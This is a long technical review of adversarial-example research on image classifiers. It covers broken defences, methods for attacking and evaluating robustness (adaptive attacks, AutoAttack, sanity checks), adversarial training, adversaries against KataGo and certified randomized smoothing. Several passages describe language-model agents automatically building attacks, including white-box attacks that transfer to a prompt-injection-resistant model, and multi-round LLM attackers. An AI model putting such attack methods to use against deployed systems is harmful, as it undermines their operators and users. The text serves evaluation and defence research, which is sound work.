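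Researchers choose which defences to attack, and if they pick the ones that look weak, the failure rate will be misleadingly high. Forty schemes are also a small sample. Zhang and colleagues put the literature on adversarial examples in computer vision at thousands of papers, covering attacks and defences together. Most defences have probably never faced an independent attack. Tramèr and colleagues selected one defence for each type of idea, but they reported every case they selected.

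The objection has less force against two of the studies. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven detection papers to appear, and Athalye and colleagues took every defence at one ICLR conference that met a fixed description, so neither group could favour easy targets. All ten detectors and seven of the nine ICLR defences failed, which makes selection a poor explanation of the record, at least for 2017 and 2018. The failure rate among recent defences that nobody has attacked is harder to estimate. The lack of a successful attack on them is not evidence of strength, and there is no clear reason to expect them to be better than the defences that drew attention.

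The count also groups together very different outcomes. Some defences fell to zero accuracy, while others lost a few percentage points and ended up level with the model they were built on. A break shows that the claimed number was wrong, but Tramèr and colleagues note that the underlying idea may still have some merit. When they removed ME-Net's preprocessing and attacked only the network behind it, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, and they did not know why. The network had not been trained on adversarial examples, and an ordinary network's accuracy would have dropped to zero.

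## How should a claim of robustness be tested?

Some of the faults in these broken defences were visible in the designers' own results, including the impossible 40% accuracy of the error-correcting-code defence and the weak white-box attack on thermometer encoding. Both papers nevertheless passed peer review.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide to testing, sets out a procedure for attacking a defence and a list of checks that can expose a faulty attack. Carlini, who had broken defensive distillation, wrote it with colleagues including Papernot, who had designed that defence.

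### The procedure

Designers start by stating a threat model, which limits what the attacker may do to the input but should not limit the attacker's method or how long the attack runs. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which someone could compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. For photographs and a perturbation limit of 8/255, they expect a white-box attack to stop improving within 1,000 steps, though they cite one case in a different setting that needed a million.

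The designers then try to break their own defence. They can start from a standard attack such as PGD, but they have to run it against the whole defence, including any preprocessing, and adapt it wherever the defence interferes with it. An attack they used to train the model is a poor test, because the model may have learned to resist that attack in particular.

Much of the work goes into choosing the loss. Tramèr and colleagues want a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to succeeding, and they found published attacks whose losses lacked this property. One was the designers' attack on the defence with a separate detector for each label, in the version that returns the label with the highest score. The attack raised the highest score among the wrong labels. Suppose the true label scores 5 and two wrong labels score 1 each. Adding 3 to every score raises this loss from 1 to 4, but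 the model still returns the true label. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong label and raised the difference between its score and the highest score of any other label. Adding 3 to every score leaves this difference unchanged.

An adaptive attack can be much simpler than the defence. One of the thirteen defences in the same study rejects a picture if a little random noise changes the model's output too much, or if gradient descent needs too many steps to change the label. Its designers attacked it with a sum of four losses, two of which needed approximate gradients. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran ordinary PGD until the model confidently gave a wrong label, then did a binary search along the straight line between that picture and the original. They moved the picture further from the boundary between labels if noise changed the output too much, and closer if changing the label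 took too many steps. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the detector rejected none of the adversarial pictures.

Attacks often succeed on different pictures, so the designers should combine their results picture by picture. Let c(a, x) be 1 if the model still labels picture x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it does not. The figure to report is

robust accuracy = meanₓ [ minₐ c(a, x) ],

which counts a picture as correct only if it survives every attack. Suppose that each of two attacks fools 40 pictures out of 100, and that 20 of these are the same. Either attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but together they fool 60 pictures, so the right figure is 40%. Carlini and colleagues note that the best single attack often comes close to the combined result. They still want the combined figure, partly because it rules out statements such as "A beats B under one attack and B beats A under another".

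The last step is to release the code and the trained model, preferably with a one-line script that runs the whole defence on an input. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the ICLR defences, they spent five times longer rebuilding them than testing them. The paper should also report accuracy on unaltered inputs. If the defence can refuse to answer, the paper should report how many natural inputs it refuses at each setting, because a detector could resist every attack by rejecting every input, which would make it useless.

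### Signs that an attack is not working

Most of the checks compare two attacks, one of which has all of the other's options and more. For instance, an attacker with a larger budget can still use any change that fits the smaller one. If the attack with more options does worse, something is wrong with it.

| Check | Expected result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Compare PGD with a single gradient step | PGD fools more pictures | An error in the iterative attack, or steps that are too large |
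| Raise the budget in stages | Accuracy falls steadily | The attack gets stuck or contains an error |
| Remove the budget | Accuracy reaches zero | The attack does not work on this model |
| Try an attack that uses no gradients | It does no better than the gradient attack, on almost every picture | The defence hides its gradients |
| Transfer examples from a similar model | They do no better than the white-box attack | The defence hides its gradients |
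| Try thousands of random changes per picture | They find nothing that the other attacks missed | The other attacks can still improve |
| Double the number of steps | Accuracy stays the same | The attack stopped too early |

The third check works because an attacker with no limit on the perturbation can replace the whole picture. Even at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, the attacker can turn every picture the same grey, so accuracy on ten equally common labels should be no higher than one in ten.

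A defence that rounds pixel values shows how the checks work together. Its gradient is zero, so PGD that starts from the original picture never changes the picture. Accuracy therefore stays at its normal level even when the budget is doubled or removed, giving a flat curve of accuracy against budget, which no real classifier can achieve. Random changes, however, occasionally fool the model by pushing some pixels across a rounding threshold. A designer who saw only the result at 8/255 would miss both signs of a problem and might conclude that the defence was excellent.

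An unusually large gap between the results of similar attacks can also be a sign of a mistake. For the detector that counts gradient steps, the designers ran PGD with two common losses. These normally give results within a few percentage points of each other, but here one succeeded 8.5% of the time and the other more than 32%. The gap made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious, so they read the code and found the missing sign operation described in the previous section.

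These checks can miss a bad evaluation. Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn readers against following it mechanically. They expect some completely ineffective defences to pass every item, while some of the strongest defences known at the time, including adversarial training, did not meet all of them. Comparing attacks is also less useful when they share a weakness. For example, randomised defences interfere with gradient attacks and with most attacks that avoid gradients, so both kinds may fail.

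### Testing the attack on known weaknesses

A researcher can test whether an attack works by running it on a model known to be vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues recommend this for any new attack, because it is easy to write one that fails against every model. The target can be a defence that others have already broken or a model the researcher has deliberately weakened.

The same idea can be used to test individual parts of a defence. If the defence makes random choices, the researcher fixes them to a single draw and attacks again. The attack should now succeed. If it still fails, randomness was not the reason it failed before. If the defence contains a rounding step, the researcher can add that step to an ordinary undefended network. If the attack fails there too, the rounding is blocking the attack but not necessarily protecting the network.

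In 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues proposed a more direct test, which plants adversarial examples in the defended model and checks whether the attack finds them. In simplified form, the tester takes a picture x and chooses a random altered version x* inside the budget. The tester then replaces the network's last layer with a rule based on the features, the list of numbers that layer receives. The rule answers "original" if an input's features are closer to those of x and "planted" if they are closer to those of x*. As long as x and x* have different features, at least one input inside the budget is certain to get the answer "planted". The rest of the network is unchanged, including any step that hides gradients.

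The original attack, with its original settings, should find an input that is classified as "planted" for nearly every picture. If it does so for only 35 pictures in 100, it has missed 65 adversarial examples that are known to exist, so its failure against the real defence is very weak evidence of robustness. Passing the test is weaker evidence about the attack than failing it, since the planted examples may be easier to find than natural ones. Trying random changes to the pictures gives some idea of the difficulty. If they also find most of the planted examples, the test is too easy to distinguish a good attack from a bad one.

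### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could still evaluate their defences incorrectly. Croce and Hein blamed the need to tune attacks by hand for every new defence, and proposed AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with fixed settings.

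- The first is Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the usual training loss. It is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size.
- The second is Auto-PGD with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio. It aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
- The third is FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label instead of the highest loss within a budget. It also uses gradients and aims at nine labels.
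- The fourth is Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. It needs the model's scores but no gradients, and stops after 5,000 queries.

A picture counts as correct only if it survives all four. The three gradient attacks run for 100 steps per attempt.

Auto-PGD addresses the step size problem that had undermined the test of one of the thirteen broken defences. It starts with steps of twice the budget, large enough to cross the whole allowed region, so that it can explore widely before smaller steps refine the result. It checks progress at set points, the first two of which come after steps 22 and 41 in a 100-step run. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving and the step size did not change at the last check. After halving, it returns to the best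 picture found so far.

The new loss deals with the saturation that made defensive distillation look robust. If z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits and y is the correct label, the basic version is

DLR = −( z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ ).

If the logits are 5, 2 and 1, and 5 belongs to the correct label, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is −(5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = −0.75. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −(500 − 200)/(500 − 100), which is also −0.75. Cross-entropy depends on the scale of the logits, and its gradient vanishes with the larger ones. Croce and Hein tested both losses on a CIFAR-10 defence with 93.5% accuracy on unaltered images. Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to 89.5% with cross-entropy and to 0% with the DLR loss.

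AutoAttack needs several attacks because any one of them can fall behind the others on a given model. Croce and Hein compared each attack with the best of the four on each model. The largest shortfall was 89 percentage points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for Auto-PGD with the new loss. They ran the package on 49 models without random components, and in 48 cases accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than ten percentage points for about a dozen. The designers of the remaining model had run PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their result with much less computation.

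#### Defences that AutoAttack overrates

Testing with AutoAttack alone can make a nearly worthless defence appear somewhat robust. *k*-Winners-Take-All, which deliberately destroys its gradients, had a reported accuracy of 52.4% in Croce and Hein's comparison. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and an attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for the defence reduced it to 0.16%.

The results of the individual attacks, however, suggested hidden gradients. The two versions of Auto-PGD left accuracy at 40% and 32%, and FAB did not fool the model on any more pictures. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left accuracy at 20%. Gradient-free attacks should not beat gradient attacks, so this pattern calls for an adaptive attack. Readers cannot see the pattern in a table that gives only the combined figure.

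Even this check takes some judgement to interpret. On the MNIST digits, Square Attack beat all three gradient attacks on eight of nine models, including the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. That network still kept 88.5% accuracy under the full package, about one point below its reported figure. The gradient attacks evidently missed some adversarial examples on it, but too few to make the original claim badly wrong.

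Tramèr and colleagues point out that AutoAttack cannot run directly on detectors, which may reject an input instead of labelling it. Croce and Hein had to change the procedure for defences with random components. They averaged 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD and left out FAB, because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a new random draw often restores the correct label. With these changes, they measured lower accuracy than had been reported in all nine cases they tried.

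Croce, Hein and others also built RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image defences that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. A fixed test makes entries comparable, since designers can't choose a weak attack for their own model. However, a defence that happens to obstruct AutoAttack's four attacks will rank too high until someone attacks it separately. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and say that it is not the ultimate attack.

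### Can a program design the attack?

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Their evidence was that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences they studied, and that AutoAttack only partly broke two defences that they broke completely. They also argued that for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it.

That argument applies to a fixed attack, but it doesn't rule out a program that reads the code of each defence and writes a new attack for it, as human experts do. Tramèr and Carlini, two of the four researchers behind the 2020 claim, later helped to measure how well language models can do this. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from published image defences and used it to test agents, which here means language models that can run code, read the results and decide what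 to do next.

#### From 1,652 papers to 51 programs

The researchers began with nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to the arXiv preprint server over ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to about 10,000 papers that might concern adversarial examples, and GPT-4o picked out 1,652 that might propose defences. They then looked for working links to code and read the remaining papers themselves. They kept 211 defences that were clearly different from one another. Dozens of variants of adversarial training exist, for example, but an attack on one would probably work on the rest, so they included only a few.

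Of the 211 papers that had released code, nearly four in five had code that still would not run after a few hours of effort, usually because it depended on outdated libraries or lacked instructions. The researchers got the code from 46 papers working, which gave 51 implementations because some papers propose several defences and some defences exist in more than one version. Code that fails to run makes a result hard to check, though the researchers stress that it is not evidence that the result is wrong.

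Another 24 defences came from an online course on evaluating robustness. The course's writers had reprogrammed published ideas to be short and easy to analyse, much like homework exercises.

#### The four steps

For each defence, the agent receives the source code, a working version of the classifier, a budget, 1,000 pictures and, optionally, the paper. It must return 1,000 altered pictures. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the researchers divided the work into four steps that a human expert would follow. The best agent on real code used Claude Sonnet 3.7, and its progress through the 51 implementations shows where it got stuck.

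1. Write the defence as a function that takes a picture as an array of numbers and returns label probabilities. It managed this for 31.
2. Make that function differentiable, so that it has gradients. It managed this for 22.
3. Take one gradient step and check that the step moves towards a wrong label. This worked for 13.
4. Extend the single step to PGD. This worked for 11.

Of the 40 failures, 20 came at the first step, before the agent reached anything specific to adversarial attacks. Another 18 came at the second and third steps, where obfuscated gradients cause trouble. In one case the agent avoided a non-differentiable component by writing its own gradient, which only summed the input pixels and gave the attack no useful direction. When PGD's gradients did not lead to adversarial examples, the agent never found the right correction. This last kind of failure fits the 2020 claim best,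 because choosing a replacement gradient requires understanding the defence. The failures at the first step look more like ordinary programming problems.

#### Success rates

An attack counts as successful if it reduces accuracy to less than half of what the model achieves on unaltered pictures.

| Attacker | Simplified defences (24) | Real code (51) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
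| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first two rows are from the March 2025 version. The last two are from the July conference version, in which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested newer models. The 13% for Sonnet 3.5 is uncertain because the March text reports 6 successes but a chart in the same version shows 9, which would be 17%.

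Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 were almost equally good at breaking the simplified defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real ones, a difference that a test on simplified defences alone would have missed. The age of the code also mattered. No model in the March version broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that version does not contain.

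Published attacks had already broken some of the defences, so an agent might have succeeded by remembering those attacks. When the researchers gave the agent the relevant attack papers, its success rate did not improve significantly, which suggests that memory contributed little. Attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

An agent probably can't score 100% under this scoring rule. In Croce and Hein's tests, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.1% accuracy on unaltered images and 44.0% under AutoAttack. Because 44.0 is slightly more than half of 87.1, AutoAttack would not have "broken" this network, even though it measured the network's robustness well. Any defence that works lowers the agent's score, and nobody knows how many of the 51 work. A successful attack also doesn't always show that the defence in the original paper fails, because the researchers simplified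 some of the defences and may have run some with poor settings.

#### Evidence from 2026

Current models would probably score higher than these. The benchmark's public table of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Sonnet 3.7, and even Opus 4 dates from 2025. The closest evidence from 2026 is about attacks on language models.

In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave agents a library of existing white-box attack algorithms, the results of those algorithms and a script for scoring new ones within a fixed computing budget. Without human involvement, the agents repeatedly proposed algorithms, tested them and tried to improve on them. Their algorithms beat more than 30 existing methods. On one task they also beat automatically tuned versions of those methods, so the agents had done more than adjust parameters. Some algorithms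 developed on small models also worked against a 70-billion-parameter model built to resist prompt injection.

This is strong evidence that agents can now improve the search part of an attack. It is weaker evidence about the part where Sonnet 3.7 failed most often, because the agents in *Claudini* had working code and a reliable score from the start. They did not have to discover that a defence was hiding its gradients or get an old library to run. Agents have broken real defences without human help, so at least some adaptive attacks can now be automated. But there is no evidence yet that an agent's failure to break a defence is as strong a sign of robustness as an expert's failure.

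*APEX* (2026) treats such a failure with suitable caution. While testing their own defence, the researchers tried the automated attacker from *AutoDojo* (2026), which adapts to defences against prompt injection. With the one language model they tried, it hardly improved on the original attacks. They left it out of their stress tests because it added little pressure, rather than listing it as another attack that their defence had survived, and said that the finding applied only to that combination of attack and model.

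### What a passed test supports

Robust accuracy measured with attacks is only an upper bound, so a reader needs some reason to think the true figure is close to it.

Tramèr and colleagues' attacks on the two versions of the detector-per-label defence stopped at 11% and 37% accuracy. They gave several reasons to think that stronger attacks would not lower accuracy much further. The defence was simple and had no component likely to hide gradients. Its detectors behaved in ways people could interpret, as other robust models had. The attacks were also simple, which left fewer places for mistakes. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. These reasons don't prove that the defence is robust to that degree, but they support the claim much better than a list of failed standard attacks would.

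A robustness estimate can occasionally be checked against a mathematical proof. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network trained in a way that makes such a proof possible. AutoAttack left 93.96% accuracy at a budget of 0.3, and the proof guarantees at least 93.32%, so the attacks overestimated the network's robust accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points. AutoAttack can be much less accurate on a defence with hidden gradients, and its estimate for *k*-Winners-Take-All was wrong by 18 points.

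A test can also overstate robustness if it stops after one round or uses only one attacker. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, language models attacked other language models in 21 scenarios. Attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time on their first attempt and 8.3–19.0% of the time when they could observe the responses and try for 15 rounds. Three attackers together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one found alone.

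Even a thorough test covers only its own threat model and images like those in the test set. Within those limits, a good result justifies believing that an attacker would probably need a better idea than the testers had, not just more computing time.

It matters a great deal who tested a defence. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-examined existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones, so most published figures came only from the designers' own attacks. Croce and Hein found lower robustness than reported in 48 of 49 cases. The typical adversarially trained model lost a few percentage points, but some other defences lost more than thirty. There is no good way to tell which group a new kind of defence belongs to until someone other than its designers has attacked it.

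## Which defences have survived strong attacks, and how much do they protect?

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks generated afresh against it, is the main defence whose published results have held up. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported for their CIFAR-10 network by less than two percentage points. A late-2020 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard includes four other published defences that kept between 0% and 1.4% under AutoAttack. (Certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof, are a separate group.)

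### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on unaltered pictures low. Mądry and colleagues replaced each picture's loss with its worst-case loss within the budget:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

E is the average over labelled pictures. The attacker solves the maximisation inside the brackets, and the developer solves the minimisation outside them. On CIFAR-10, one training step works as follows.

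1. Take a small batch of training pictures with their correct labels.
2. Attack each picture with seven steps of PGD against the current weights.
3. Compute how the loss on these altered pictures depends on the weights, keeping the correct labels and treating the perturbations as fixed.
4. Move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, discard the altered pictures and take the next batch.

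The third step treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Its conditions don't hold exactly here, because the networks aren't smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Even so, Mądry and colleagues saw the loss under attack fall steadily during training.

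In the linear example with 3,072 inputs, the inner maximum has an exact solution. The attacker reduces the correct label's lead by ε · Σ|wᵢ|, which came to 0.96, so adversarial training tries to raise

lead − ε · Σ|wᵢ|.

Increasing the size of a weight helps only if its input favours the correct label by more than ε, or about 0.031, on average. Otherwise, training shrinks the weight to zero. An ordinary classifier would keep thousands of these weak inputs because together they improve its accuracy. This is a simplified explanation of why robust models tend to do worse on unaltered photographs.

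### Why the attacks have to be fresh and strong

If a developer computes one adversarial example per picture before training and uses only this fixed set, the model can learn to label those examples correctly while many others still fool it. In repeated PGD runs by Mądry and colleagues, the perturbations found for one picture were about as far apart as random ones and nearly perpendicular to each other. An attack that runs during training searches for examples that still fool the current weights.

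Attacks generated afresh during training can still be too weak to teach robustness. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on examples from the fast gradient sign method, which takes only one step. When the attack was allowed to make larger changes to the pictures, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of changes it produces, but they did poorly on unaltered pictures and had no robustness to projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many steps. When only smaller changes are allowed, one step often finds nearly the same examples as PGD, so training on one-step attacks works better.

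The network also has to be large enough. Small networks trained against PGD gave every picture the same label, even though they could learn to classify unaltered pictures accurately. Mądry and colleagues used a version of their CIFAR-10 network with layers ten times as wide.

The protection depends heavily on which network the attacker can use to build adversarial examples. Examples built on an ordinary network barely affected the robust one, which kept about 86% accuracy. Examples built on a separately trained copy of the robust network reduced its accuracy to 64.2%, still well above its accuracy when the attacker had full access. An attacker using a substitute model therefore gains little unless the substitute is robust too.

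### From 44% to 74%

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) lists the robust accuracy of published models. The table below gives the best result up to each year. Each model is dated by the year in its RobustBench name. The 2018 figure is from the older leaderboard. An ordinary network scores 0% on both tests.

| Year | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | ImageNet, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | no entry |
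| 2019 | 59.5% | 29.2% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 38.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 38.1% |
| 2022 | 66.6% | 47.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 59.6% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 59.7% |

The tables have no models from 2025 or 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 RobustBench models in July 2026, and the newest were also from 2024. It gives a higher top figure for CIFAR-10, 75.28%, for a version of the 2024 record network with an extra processing step after training. RobustBench lists that version at 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the network without the step. RobustBench aims to show the best known estimate, including results from attacks stronger than AutoAttack, so 75.28% is probably the AutoAttack result and 73.10% the result of a stronger attack. The safer figure for the top of the table is 73.71%, though better models may exist elsewhere.

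Comparisons within the tables show roughly what drove the gains. More data helped a great deal. In one 2020 paper, the same type of network reached 65.9% robust accuracy with additional pictures and 57.1% without them. A year later, that type of network reached 66.1% with pictures from a generative model, so artificial data could help about as much. Better generators then helped further, and a smaller type of network went from 63.4% in 2021 to 67.3% in 2023.

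Size mattered as well. In the 2021 paper on generated pictures, an 18-layer network reached 58.5% and a much larger one 66.1%.

Researchers also improved the loss. A popular choice since 2019 is TRADES, which adds two terms:

L(f(x), y) + β · max_δ D(f(x), f(x + δ)).

The first term rewards the correct label on the unaltered picture. In the second, D measures how much the model's probabilities change under attack, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The 2019 TRADES model kept 53.1% accuracy under attack, nine points more than the network of Mądry and colleagues, which had the same architecture. The loss may not explain the whole difference, because other training details can differ between papers.

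Adversarial training accounts for nearly all of this progress, partly because RobustBench generally excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation for each input.

### A projected ceiling near 90%

How far can more data and larger networks go? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial pictures. They then fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict the loss from the size of the network and its training set. One had the form

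loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. B and E also depend on how closely the artificial pictures resemble real ones. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and E remains. With perfect artificial pictures, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated E at 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

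The formulas indicated that the previous record network, with 267 million weights, was too large for its amount of training data. A network with 79 million weights then beat it by about one percentage point with the same training compute. With more compute, Bartoldson and colleagues reached the current 73.71%.

However, reaching the ceiling this way looks infeasible. They estimate that human-level performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern processors. Their record network took a little over 10^21 operations, roughly a billion times fewer.

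Bartoldson and colleagues also checked whether people could do better than 90%. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 test pictures that the record network got wrong under AutoAttack. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set is 90.46%. The attack had changed what a person sees in some of the pictures. The team classified 727 as invalid because too few of the labellers, who included GPT-4, recognised the original object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

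This suggests that a budget of 8/255 is slightly too large for CIFAR-10, since some changes within it alter the true label. A perfect score is then impossible, and the benchmark somewhat understates the networks' robustness. The altered labels explain only a small part of the gap, because the network is still wrong on about one in five of the valid pictures.

The close match between the projected ceiling and the human score is weaker evidence than it looks. The projection extends far beyond any experiment, and the human score comes from only three people, all of whom worked on the study. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so the human score of 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would withstand an attack aimed at them. No model in RobustBench's tables has come closer to the ceiling since, so the projection remains largely untested.

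### What the protection costs

On unaltered pictures, the network design of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Across all the models that Bunzel could match with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, the average loss in accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs like CIFAR-10 but with 100 labels, the average loss was 17.5 points, or 14.0 if only exact matches count.

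The best robust models do better than these averages. The record CIFAR-10 network classifies 93.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 94.8% for the ordinary network in RobustBench's table. But the record network trained on 500 million samples, and an ordinary network might also have improved with that much data. The best ordinary classifiers in Bunzel's comparison reach 99.5%, so the record network makes about twelve times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as they do.

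Training against a ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Faster methods exist, but they can fail abruptly. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares several on a small network. FreeAT, which saves time by using each gradient calculation to update both the attack and the weights, kept 40.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255 and 0% at 16/255. Full PGD training kept 47.0% and 22.3% at the same budgets. At 32/255 it kept 11.5%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten labels.

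**Attacks outside the budget.** The handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues was robust up to the budget of 0.3 used in training, but its accuracy fell sharply at slightly larger budgets. Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on other kinds of change. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training helps on average across the standard set of such corruptions.

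An attacker can choose the type of attack that a defence handles worst, though. *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) discusses defences meant to cover several types of attack or to work against new ones. In a broad test, the best of them kept only 3.3% accuracy against the most damaging type of attack. Dai and colleagues doubt that any single model will withstand all future types. They propose judging a defence partly by how quickly its developer can update it after a new attack appears.

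### Go programs that lost again after retraining

The game of Go offers a test of such updates without a perturbation budget. In 2022, researchers trained an adversary program to beat KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. The adversary found a strategy based on cyclic groups of stones, which KataGo misjudged.

In December of that year, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which this attack was under way. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo gradually became immune to the original adversary. The researchers then trained the adversary further against the updated KataGo, and it won again. Each gain in win rate took more computing power than it had against the unprotected program, so they thought that much more training on such positions might eventually make exploiting KataGo require too much computing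 power to be practical.

KataGo's developers added more positions as online players discovered variations, until these positions made up a few tenths of a percent of the training games. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested the strongest network from the end of 2023, which had received over twice as much of this training as a version from that May. A new adversary beat it in 91% of games when KataGo's search was limited to 512 positions per move. The adversary got KataGo to give away two stones over and over, without using the cyclic strategy. This attack weakens when KataGo searches much more deeply. Even so, a human expert could reproduce the attacks, so an opponent doesn't need a trained adversary to use them.

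This defence was closer to training on a fixed set of attacks than to the method of Mądry and colleagues, because the training positions came from strategies that people already knew and no adversary searched for new weaknesses during training. It worked against the attack it had seen but failed against a different one, much as we would expect if defences need to train on fresh attacks. The experiments don't show whether generating new adversaries throughout training would have made the defence robust, but Go would be a hard test of that approach, because an adversary may play any legal move.

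### Steady progress or a toy problem?

Most claims in this field fail under independent testing, but defences have made real progress on CIFAR-10. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of pictures that the best model gets wrong under attack fell from 56% to 26% on the same test, or about five percentage points a year.

Rando and colleagues are much more pessimistic about the same decade. They argue that if researchers can't make progress on well-defined problems like this one, there is little hope for the vaguer problems of language models. The results partly support this view. The best network in the tables still fails on about a quarter of very small images, and much of the improvement came from using more data and computing power with a training objective from 2017. ImageNet accuracy rose by only 0.12 points from 2023 to 2024.

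Whether this is a toy problem also depends on whether invisible changes matter outside the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that for years they were mostly a theoretical curiosity, since real attackers had simpler methods, but argue that this changed when people began asking chatbots to judge images. A user sees an ordinary photograph while the chatbot describes something else, and has no reason to suspect the mismatch. Training the chatbot to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, because its answer matches what it perceives. If they are right, solving this problem would have practical value.

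On the evidence so far, adversarial training is a stable design with measurable strength, but it offers weak protection for a security measure. An attacker who fails with one picture can usually try another. If the record network's 73.7% applied independently to each picture, an attacker with ten pictures would have about a 95% chance of fooling it at least once. At the projected ceiling of 90%, the chance would still be about 65%.

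## What has been proved about robustness, for and against?

The record CIFAR-10 network's 73.7% robust accuracy is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the model's answer on a given input. Its certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. No attack within the budget can push accuracy below this figure, so it is a lower bound. Other theorems show that some kinds of robustness are impossible, difficult to achieve or hard to check.

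### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To label a picture, g runs f on many copies of it, each with random Gaussian noise added to every pixel value, and returns the label that f gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how much protection this method provides.

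Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, A, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. No change to x with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer of g. With only two labels, the proof goes as follows.

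1. An attacker who moves the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, which limits how much the vote can change.
2. Many different classifiers would give label A a share of p_A on the old cloud. The one that gives A the smallest share on the new cloud has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. This follows from an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two distributions apart.
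3. For this worst classifier, A's share on the new cloud is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). That is more than half whenever ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which equals R when p_B = 1 − p_A.

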